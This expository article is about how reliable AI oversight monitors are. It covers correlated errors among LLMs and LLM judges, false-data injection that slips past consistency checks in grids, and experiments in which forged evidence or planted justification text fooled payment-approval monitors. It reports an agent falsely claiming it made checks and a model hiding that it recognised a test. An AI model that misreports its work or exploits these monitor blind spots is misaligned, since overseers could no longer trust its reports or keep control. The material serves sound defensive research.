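An AI agent may write that it checked the vendor record before paying an invoice, while the log of its actions shows that it never opened the record. Comparing the two reveals the false report. The software that runs the agent writes the log, so a convincing report cannot hide the mismatch unless the model can also alter the log. But if the agent opened the record and misread the account number, its report matches the log and the payment still goes to the wrong account.

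Written reasoning can also leave out part of what a model computes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing a model's text with its actions becomes less useful if the text contains less of the reasoning behind those actions.

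Researchers therefore try to read the internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models built at Anthropic to do this. One turns a list of numbers from inside the target model into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The two are trained to make the recovered numbers as close as possible to the originals. A description that leaves out important information should make the numbers harder to recover.

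The method found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods. Such cases show that a model's internal activity and its text can diverge, but not how often they do.

Both models in the pair start as copies of the target model, so they may share its misconceptions. Training rewards them for recovering the numbers, not directly for producing a true or readable description, so a description could contain a false detail and still let the second model recover the numbers well.

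Simpler internal signals can also change meaning. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is correct from six signals, including the probability the model assigns to its final answer. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability raised the formula's estimate that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, and lowered it when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that a long chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before the model writes it, so the probability measures commitment more than correctness. The reversal did not occur in the larger model. A developer who sets an alarm threshold in one mode would need to retest it in the other.

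According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are most useful when a model represents something internally but leaves it out of its text.

### What all the channels share

A model's samples, related forecasts and internal readings all come from the same weights, usually working on the same documents. Suppose a forged invoice e-mail reads exactly like one from a supplier that really has changed banks. If the model receives nothing else, its answers and internal activity will differ between the two cases only by random variation. Any check that uses only those answers and that activity will raise an alarm equally often for the honest request and the fraudulent one, whatever threshold the developer sets.

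*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy as depending only on the distribution of the model's own outputs. Drawing more samples therefore gives a more precise estimate of that distribution but no new information about the supplier.

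## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Repeated samples from one model all come from the same weights, while a second model has different weights. Researchers have tested how much this difference helps by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. The models make some different mistakes, but they share far more mistakes than they would if they failed independently. Measurements of the overlap range from about a tenth to almost nine tenths, largely because researchers counted different things.

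### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM covers 71 models and 14,042 questions.

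On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard the average was 42%, but most questions there have nine wrong options, so random choice would produce about 13%. Agreement was therefore further above chance on Hugging Face's leaderboard than on HELM.

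Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, even if they err independently, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If each model independently picked the most tempting of three wrong options 75% of the time, two models would give the same answer on about 59% of the questions they both got wrong. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities in how the companies built the models. A monitor that compares answers misses these shared errors whatever their cause.

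Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. The table gives each effect in percentage points, holding the other recorded features fixed.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same underlying model design | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

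Choosing models from different companies thus removes only a small part of the overlap. The large effect of accuracy on HELM may partly reflect shared designs, which many companies do not disclose. A company's name can also be a poor guide to a model's origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a developer who used one to check the other would in effect have had a single channel. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

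Shared errors also distort grades when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge wrongly marks 9% of all the weaker model's answers correct. Both are right on 55%, so the weaker model scores 64% instead of 60%. A model better than the judge scores too low, because it gets no credit for right answers to questions the judge got wrong. Kim and colleagues found both patterns on HELM.

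### Correcting for accuracy

Two models that are each right 90% of the time must give the same right answer on at least 80% of questions, however different they are. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed one that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy and chance. For two models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and questions with *k* options, the expected agreement is

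*c* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both pick the same wrong option by chance. The similarity is then

κ = (observed agreement − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models give the same answer on 75% of four-option questions. If each is right 60% of the time, *c* is 0.41 and κ is 0.57. If each is right 80% of the time, *c* is 0.65 and κ is only 0.28, because accuracy alone explains more of the agreement. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options, so a model split 51–49 between two options counts as similar to one split 49–51, even though their first choices differ.

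Goel and colleagues used this measure to study nine judges grading 39 models. The judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether free-text answers to 8,707 questions were right. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. These included models from other companies, so preventing a model from judging its own work does not remove the bias.

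Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend, but they could not show what does. Their data were limited to multiple-choice questions.

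### How much does a different model family help?

If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Making the judges slightly more accurate can therefore prevent more shared errors than making their errors less correlated.

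*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested whether different models make different mistakes, using probes to read the verdicts of 15 open models from five families from their internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of probe, that share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. A second model's disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

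The same experiment tested whether the models' internal activity shows differences that don't appear in their text. Pairs of probes accepted fewer false claims together than pairs of text answers did (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

Adding more judges runs into the same difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLM judges. A standard formula converts *n* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

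*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were right on 290 of the test's items, and all nine were wrong on 51, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. If they gave the same wrong label on all 51, then 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. About half of the shared errors were false reports of a contradiction.

### A ceiling on votes and routers

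A developer with several models can take a vote or use a router, a program that sends each question to the model predicted to answer it best. Chen proves that the accuracy of either method cannot exceed one minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong, because on those questions there is no right answer to choose. The limit does not apply to a system that can write a new answer or consult outside evidence.

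A majority vote can fall far short of this ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Flagging any disagreement would catch about 90% of the vote's errors, because the vote was wrong on 15.7% of questions and all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. It would also flag many questions that the majority got right.

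Chen measured the all-wrong rate, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, every model failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems that all of them had answered, or 5.2%. The best model scored 83.6%, so even a perfect router, which would send each problem to a model that gets it right if any model does, could have beaten it by at most 11.2 percentage points.

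The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because it rests on only 17 cases. A sample of 330 would contain 17 or more such problems only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 3.0%, and 17 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 8.1%. The calculation treats the problems as a random sample of their kind, so the interval does not apply to other kinds of task.

Chen also predicted the rate from the correlations between pairs of models, assuming that a question's difficulty affects all models and that the rest of each model's performance is independent. The prediction was 2.1%, or about 7 problems. The observed rate was 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. This ratio depends heavily on the type of correlation used. An earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable type and got a ratio of 32.

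Chen found that the error in the prediction grew with the number of models. This would happen if there were some questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose 5% of questions are like this, and each model independently fails on 20% of the rest. Two models would then both fail on 8.8% of questions, and five would all fail on 5.03%, but adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%.

### The effect of multiple choice

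The format of a question greatly affects how often all models get it wrong. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice graduate science questions and found none that every model got wrong. Chen then gave the questions to 18 models without the answer options. Among the 79 questions with complete results, there were 10 that all 18 models got wrong (12.7%, with an interval of 6.2% to 22.0%).

Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 18 models knew nothing and guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong on only 0.6% of questions. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can answer. A router can't use a lucky guess because it can't recognise one.

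The free-response figure also depends on the grading. Five LLM judges decided by majority whether an answer matched the reference. The all-wrong rate rises to 24.1% if all five judges must accept an answer for it to count as correct, and falls to 3.8% if only one must. The judges could also share errors.

Chen's tasks all have checkable answers, but many decisions that AI monitors make do not, such as whether a supplier's explanation for a new bank account is believable. A developer cannot use the all-wrong rate from mathematics as the rate for such decisions, and could measure the latter only through later events or human investigation.

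### Could the answer key be wrong?

If a problem's reference answer is wrong, the test marks correct solutions as wrong. Such problems would raise the number of problems that every model appears to fail, and could make models look more alike than they are. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

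Reference errors can be common even in carefully made tests. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI reviewed its FrontierMath benchmark, then revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. But in some tests, reference errors explain few of the shared failures. *Physics* (2025) checked 157 reference answers where two Qwen models had given the same answer and been marked wrong, and confirmed errors in only 6 of the references.

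Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* reports that another model, GPT-5, scored 99.4% at its high reasoning setting, which leaves about three of the 500 problems marked wrong. Unless GPT-5 had memorised wrong reference answers, such answers can account for only about three of Chen's 17 cases.

The same score raises a different doubt about the 5.2%. The share of problems that every model in a group gets wrong can't exceed the error rate of the best model, so adding one that scores 99.4% would have lowered the figure to around 0.6% or less. Chen also left out dedicated reasoning models and limited the length of answers, which probably made some problems harder. The 5.2% therefore applies to the models and settings tested and doesn't show how many problems are beyond current AI.

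The grading program could also be at fault. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that two automatic graders for MATH-500 rejected some correct answers because of formatting. For example, both rejected a plain "C" when the reference answer had the letter in a special typeface. An error like this can fail every model on the same problem, which pushes the all-wrong rate above the rate predicted from pairs. About ten such problems would account for the excess Chen found on MATH-500. Chen corrected an earlier grading error but does not report checking the 17 cases by hand. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) shows what such a check would involve by sorting apparent failures into errors by the model, the grader and the benchmark.

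Chen's programming test is better protected against grading errors because it includes only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems (7.9%), 3.1 times as many as predicted. Because there are only five such cases, the 90% interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.5 to 6.2.

Wrong reference answers could also contribute to the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Suppose 3% of the reference answers in a four-option test are wrong, and two models' real errors are independent and random. If each model answers 60% of the questions correctly, they will give the same answer to 36% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each answers 85% correctly, that figure rises to 60%, because many of their supposed errors are correct answers marked wrong. Wrong reference answers don't explain all the overlap,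 however, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* still found a correlation of 0.28 between models' text answers on a curated set of simple statements with almost no labelling errors.

### Predicting shared failures without an answer key

A developer choosing models for a new task may have no reference answers with which to measure shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* proposes comparing how models write instead. The method uses file compression, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two responses have similar patterns, compressing them together saves space. With *C* for compressed size, the distance between responses *x* and *y* is

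(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 800 bytes together, the distance is (800 − 400)/500 = 0.8. If they compress to 600, it is 0.4. Responses can seem close because they have similar lengths or use the same characters, so the researchers shuffled each response's bytes, measured the distances again and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances predicted. What remains reflects the order and structure of the text. The researchers treat this as indirect evidence of how a model produces its answers, though they did not observe the process.

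The researchers calculated these distances for 38 models from their responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on every benchmark, after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their responses. The average correlation was −0.22, so writing differences explain only about 5% of the remaining variation in shared wrong answers. The correlation weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 when the researchers used two stronger methods of comparing meaning.

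Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave wrong majority votes on 11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally accurate groups. The number of questions on which all five were wrong fell by only about 0.4 per 100. The measure can therefore help a developer choose between similar groups of models, but most shared errors remain.

### Why the measured overlap varies so much

Tan and colleagues found that a second model repeated 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors. This is far below Kim and colleagues' 60%, but the two results are compatible because they use different denominators and conditions.

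Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 200 wrong. B gets 80 wrong, all of them among A's 200, and on 40 of those 80 both models give the same wrong answer. On 100 questions, A gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and on 10 of those B also gives that answer in every sample.

| What the measure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong, as in Kim and colleagues | 40 of 80 | 50% |
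| A's self-consistent errors that B repeats just as consistently, as in Tan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Questions on which every model is wrong, as in Chen | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |
| Questions on which a comparison of A and B misses an error | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |

The tasks also differ. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, which leave far more room for different mistakes than multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Their second model was also much larger and probably knew some facts that the first one didn't. Neither the 60% nor the 9.6% is the rate of undetected errors, which also depends on how often the models are wrong.

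### When channels communicate

In nearly all these tests, the models answered separately. If one model sees another's answer first, any mistake in that answer becomes part of its input. Suppose two judges each misjudge 10% of payments, independently of each other. Both are wrong on 1% of payments. If the second judge instead copies the first one's verdict half the time, both are wrong on 5.5%, although neither judge's error rate has changed. Their agreement rises from 82% to 91%, so an operator who trusts agreement would think the system had improved.

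Agents that work as a team can also divide a task so that none of them checks the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible.

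Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and only 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on another task, therefore did not predict how its teams would behave.

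Records of the sepsis runs suggest that this happened because agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. The gap averaged 24 points across the models and shrank to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender. Another Claude model classified the behaviours after seeing each run's outcome, which could have influenced the classifications.

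Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chat sometimes helped on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification.

The experiment shows that counting reviewers can greatly overstate the number of independent channels. A programmer who checks one module has not traced how a patient's record leads to the decision to treat, so reviewers could approve eight separate modules without any of them checking that decision. The experiment used models from only one company and did not measure whether the agents made the same factual mistakes.

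## What can corrupt every channel at once?

The shared failures described so far had accidental causes, such as water in two sensors or a mistake that several models had learned, but an intruder can also create one on purpose. If someone adds 10 degrees to each of the boiler's three readings, water at 180 °C appears to be at 190 °C. No alarm sounds, because the three readings still agree.

The same attack works on sensors that measure different quantities. In the notation of the parity relations, an intruder who adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings *y* = *Hx* stays hidden, because healthy sensors would give the same readings if the true state were *x* + *c*. For the three thermometers, *H* is a column of three ones and *c* is 10, so the intruder adds (10, 10, 10).

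The same holds when the operator calculates an estimate *z* of the state from noisy readings and uses the residual *y* − *Hz*. The false data also shift the estimate by *c*, and the new residual is

(*y* + *Hc*) − *H*(*z* + *c*) = *y* − *Hz*

which is the same as before the tampering.

### False readings in a power grid

Electricity grid operators rely on this kind of check. A control centre estimates the state of the whole grid from meter readings across the network, then looks for bad data by testing whether the readings differ too much from the values the estimate implies. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an intruder who knows the grid's layout can shift the estimate and still pass this test.

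They also calculated that with *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an intruder who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always falsify readings and still pass the consistency check. With three thermometers measuring one temperature, the intruder needs all three. The water pipe has three flow meters and two unknown flows, so two meters are enough. For example, the intruder can raise the readings of the main meter and one branch meter by the same amount.

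In a large grid, an intruder can need far fewer meters, because each unknown quantity affects only the meters near it. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. Controlling ten meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. An intruder who did not care which quantity was wrong needed only four well-chosen meters. With 30% of the meters picked at random, the intruder could pass the test about 60% of the time in this grid, but only about 10% of the time in a grid with 118 nodes.

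These simulations assume a very capable intruder. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the grid's layout changes often as equipment goes in and out of service, and that normally only the control centre has the current one. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong. The simulations also use a simplified linear model, which is less accurate for large grids.

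The blind spot remains even without the linear model. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, analysed the nonlinear equations of real alternating-current grids. The residual measures how far the actual readings are from the set of all readings that some possible state of the grid could produce, so false readings in or close enough to that set pass the test. Xiao and Weng also found that an intruder may not need the grid's exact layout, because past measurements reveal much of the set's shape. They conclude that grids need other defences besides consistency tests.

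### When can an operator recover the true state?

Sometimes an operator can work out the true state despite the tampering, but this takes more sensors than detecting the tampering does. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) shows that when an intruder can make up to *s* sensors report anything, the operator can always recover the state if and only if the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2*s* were removed.

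The number is 2*s* because the operator does not know which sensors are giving false readings. Suppose two different states could each explain the readings if some set of *s* sensors were false. Together the two sets contain at most 2*s* sensors, and all the remaining sensors fit both states. If those remaining sensors determine the state, they can't fit two different ones, so only one state can explain the readings.

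If an intruder controls one of three thermometers, the operator can still recover the temperature by taking the majority reading. Guaranteed recovery requires that the remaining sensors still determine the temperature after removing any group twice as large as the number the intruder controls. With one false reading, that means removing two thermometers, and the one left is enough. With two false readings, it would mean removing four thermometers when there are only three. Shoukry and Tabuada note that guaranteed recovery is impossible once an intruder controls half of the sensors or more.

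Detection requires only that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any *s* sensors are removed. This is why the three flow meters can reveal that one of them is false but not which one. Any two meters give both branch flows, but one alone does not.

Readings taken over time can make it possible to recover a system's state when a single set of readings would not. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give a condition that covers both cases. For recovery to be possible with up to *s* corrupted sensors, any two different starting states must lead to different readings, at some moment, on more than 2*s* sensors.

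For example, suppose a vehicle moves at a constant speed and has three position sensors. Two successive readings from the same sensor give the speed, so each sensor alone determines both position and speed. The operator can then recover both even if one sensor is false. This is no longer possible if a speedometer replaces one of the position sensors. If the two remaining position sensors differ by a steady 10 metres, both are consistent with the speedometer, and the operator can't tell which position is right.

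*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports methods that can recover the state under certain conditions even when half or more of the sensors give false readings. The theorem still holds because it concerns recovery whatever the intruder does. If three of five thermometers give three different false values, for instance, the two accurate ones can be identified because they are the only pair that agrees. This method fails if the intruder makes the three false values equal.

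### Protected sensors, authenticated messages and secret signals

One defence is to put some sensors out of the intruder's reach. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a basic set of measurements, meaning enough to determine the state, is necessary and sufficient to detect the tampering that Liu and colleagues described. For the boiler, one protected thermometer is enough, because its reading will differ from the other two as soon as the intruder shifts them. The pipe needs two protected flow meters, and a grid with hundreds of unknown quantities needs hundreds of protected measurements.

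No sensor is perfectly safe. In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) call absolute protection a very strong assumption. They instead treat a meter's security as dependent on how much the operator spends on it, and look for the cheapest adequate defence.

Many intruders alter the messages that sensors send rather than the sensors. A sensor can prevent this by attaching a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from the reading with a secret key. An intruder without the key can't produce a valid tag for a false reading. But the tag takes up space in the message, and a message on the standard network in cars carries only 64 bits of data.

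Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore studied what happens when sensors authenticate only some of their messages. Between authenticated readings, the intruder can push the state estimate away from the truth. The next authenticated reading reflects the true state, so a large error in the estimate produces a large residual. Even an intruder who knows which messages are authenticated must keep the error small or risk an alarm. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages was enough to keep control performance satisfactory.

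Authentication shows that a reading came from the sensor unchanged, but not that the reading is correct. If someone holds a heater against a thermometer, the thermometer attaches a valid authentication tag to the wrong temperature.

A third defence works even when every sensor reading may be false. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while the centrifuges ran too fast. The recorded readings were consistent with each other because they had once been true. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) proposes adding a small random signal to the commands that drive the machinery and keeping it hidden from the sensors. In the boiler, the controller could raise and lower the heater's power slightly at random. The water temperature should follow these changes predictably, but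 a recording from yesterday would not.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under suitable conditions, compromised sensors can avoid detection only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero over time. This holds even if all the sensors are compromised and coordinate their false readings. The proof requires a good model of how the machinery responds, and the equipment that adds the signal must not be compromised. The signal also disturbs the process a little.

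### A test with payment monitors

For AI monitors, false text is the closest equivalent to false sensor data. Zanolini measured how far false text spreads in a study of monitors that approve or block payments, using fictional suppliers and payments. As in the earlier invoice example, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and the evidence sources are the invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record and the supplier's portal. Each source gives the correct account and amount. The agent also attaches a written justification.

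Four small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) each served as three monitors, one per source, for twelve in all. Every monitor read the request, the proposed payment and the agent's justification, but only one of the three sources. This makes it possible to tell whether monitors fail together because they share a model, share a source, or all read the justification.

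The study tested tampering meant to make monitors either approve a fraud or block a correct payment. Zanolini repeated each kind of tampering on many payments and recorded which monitors gave the wrong verdict on at least half. Without tampering, no monitor approved any of 20 frauds, and each blocked at most 3 of 20 correct payments.

The first run was a pilot with 2,200 test cases. Zanolini pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting data. The pilot used a classical theory from distributed computing, in which a designer makes one list of the groups of machines that may fail together. If two groups on the list together include every machine, no voting rule can be both safe and useful. In the pilot, two groups together included all twelve monitors, and under the pre-registered criteria, a planned larger study did not go ahead.

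Zanolini then noticed that the groups differed with the aim of the tampering. Forged evidence made monitors approve frauds, but only the four that read the forged source. Text in the justification made eight to ten monitors block correct payments, and these spanned several model families and all three sources. A payment is either fraudulent or correct, so both kinds of error can't occur on the same payment. This suggested keeping a separate list for each kind of error. Because Zanolini had formed the idea after seeing the data, he tested it in a second pre-registered run, with new payments, new text and 6,560 test cases.

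### How far the tampering reached

The second run confirmed the pattern for frauds. The groups that tampering fooled into approving a fraud were exactly the three groups of four monitors that share a source. In about 0.1% of fraud cases, one monitor outside the affected group also approved. Text in the justification, which every monitor reads, never made any model family approve even half of the frauds.

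Tampering with a source sometimes worked without a forged account number. In the pilot, a notice claiming that the supplier's account had changed led the monitor reading it to approve the fraud in 48% of cases for Qwen, 45% for Llama, 33% for Gemma and 1% for Ministral.

Text written to block payments spread much further across models. The second run included 38 such texts, each written to target one or two model families. All 38 made Ministral block at least half of the correct payments, whichever family they targeted. Seventeen did so for Qwen, nine for Llama and none for Gemma, counting each family's three monitors together. The effect depended mostly on how readily each model followed instructions in the material it was checking. Model family explained little, although Zanolini had predicted that monitors from the same family would tend to block together.

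The justification was the shared cause. When Zanolini hid it from copies of the twelve monitors, the texts lost almost all their effect, and each family's rate of wrongly blocked payments stayed within 5 percentage points of normal.

He later ran a sample of the pilot's cases on larger models, without pre-registration. Forged evidence again fooled only the monitors that read it. Even Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were fooled when they read it, since a strong model that sees only a forged invoice has nothing to compare it with. The models differed much more in their response to text in the justification.

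| Model | Correct payments blocked because of text in the justification |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | 0% |

Model size did not predict the results well, because Gemma was the smallest model and DeepSeek is far larger than the other three small ones. The zeros are also less reassuring than they look, because the texts in this comparison targeted the small models. Zanolini tested Opus with text written for it and got no wrong verdicts in 640 attempts, which puts the true rate below about 1.2% for that kind of text. A second set of texts made Opus block 11 of 320 correct payments.

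In those 11 cases, Opus treated the evidence as unreliable because the invoice contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, although every field matched. In a follow-up test, Opus blocked 30% of correct payments whose invoice contained such a line, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek blocked none. This caution is defensible in a single reviewer, but it gives an outsider a way to stop legitimate payments.

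### Counting sources instead of votes

Four monitors read each source, so a forged source can produce four wrong approvals. A simple vote therefore needs at least five approvals to be safe. But text that persuades eight monitors to block leaves only four to approve a correct payment, so the vote blocks it. Changing the number of approvals required only trades one problem for the other.

Zanolini instead proposes a rule that approves a payment only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources. Approval from four monitors that all read the same forged invoice is not enough, but approval from two is enough if one read the vendor record and the other read the portal. The table compares this rule with several kinds of vote on tampering that was not used to choose the rules' settings.

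| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote, favouring monitors that did well earlier | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

The weighted vote, the best of the counting rules, blocked about eight times as many correct payments as the two-source rule. Nearly all the payments in this test involved tampering, so the figures do not predict how often either rule would block payments in ordinary business. The gap also narrowed, to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points, when the rules were tested on texts aimed at a model family new to them. In three of four such tests, it was below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

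The two-source rule lets a payment through if a forged invoice fools the monitors that read it and just one monitor on another source makes an ordinary mistake. This is how the 0.1% of frauds got past the rule. Requiring two approvals from outside any one source stopped all of them but raised the share of correct payments that were blocked to 13.2%.

### When no rule can work

A good rule should be safe (it approves no fraud) and live (it blocks no correct payment). Whether such a rule exists depends on what can be tampered with. For example, in a system with three monitors, one language model reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a rule-based program compares the payment with the vendor record.

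Suppose a payment is correct, but text in the justification leads both models to block it, and only the program approves. Now suppose a payment is fraudulent, and someone has forged the vendor record to match it. Both models block it because their own sources contain the true account number, while the program approves. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them must give the same answer. A rule that approves the payment would let the fraud through, while a rule that refuses it would let anyone who can plant the text stop a correct payment.

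Replacing the model on the portal with a second program solves the problem.

| What the intruder does | Right decision | Who approves, with two models and one program | Who approves, with one model and two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants text that persuades models to block | Pay | The program on the vendor record | Both programs |
| Forges the vendor record to match a fraud | Refuse | The program on the vendor record | The program on the vendor record |
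| Forges the vendor record so that it contradicts a correct payment | Pay | Both models | The model and the program on the portal |

With two programs, a correct payment always keeps two approvals and a fraud gets only one, so the two-source rule always makes the right decision. In general, a group of monitors that tampering can fool into approving and a group that it can fool into blocking must never together include every monitor. Zanolini calls this the *cross-cover condition*. A rule that is both safe and live exists exactly when this condition holds. The condition applies even if the forgery and the planted text never occur on the same payment, because the rule has to be ready for both.

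Zanolini had predicted that the twelve language-model monitors would meet this condition, but they did not. One text made ten of them block at least half of the correct payments. The two that still approved, Qwen and Gemma, were both reading the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud, so no rule based on the twelve verdicts can handle both cases. The text that broke the condition targeted only one model family, and six others written to break it by targeting two families at once failed.

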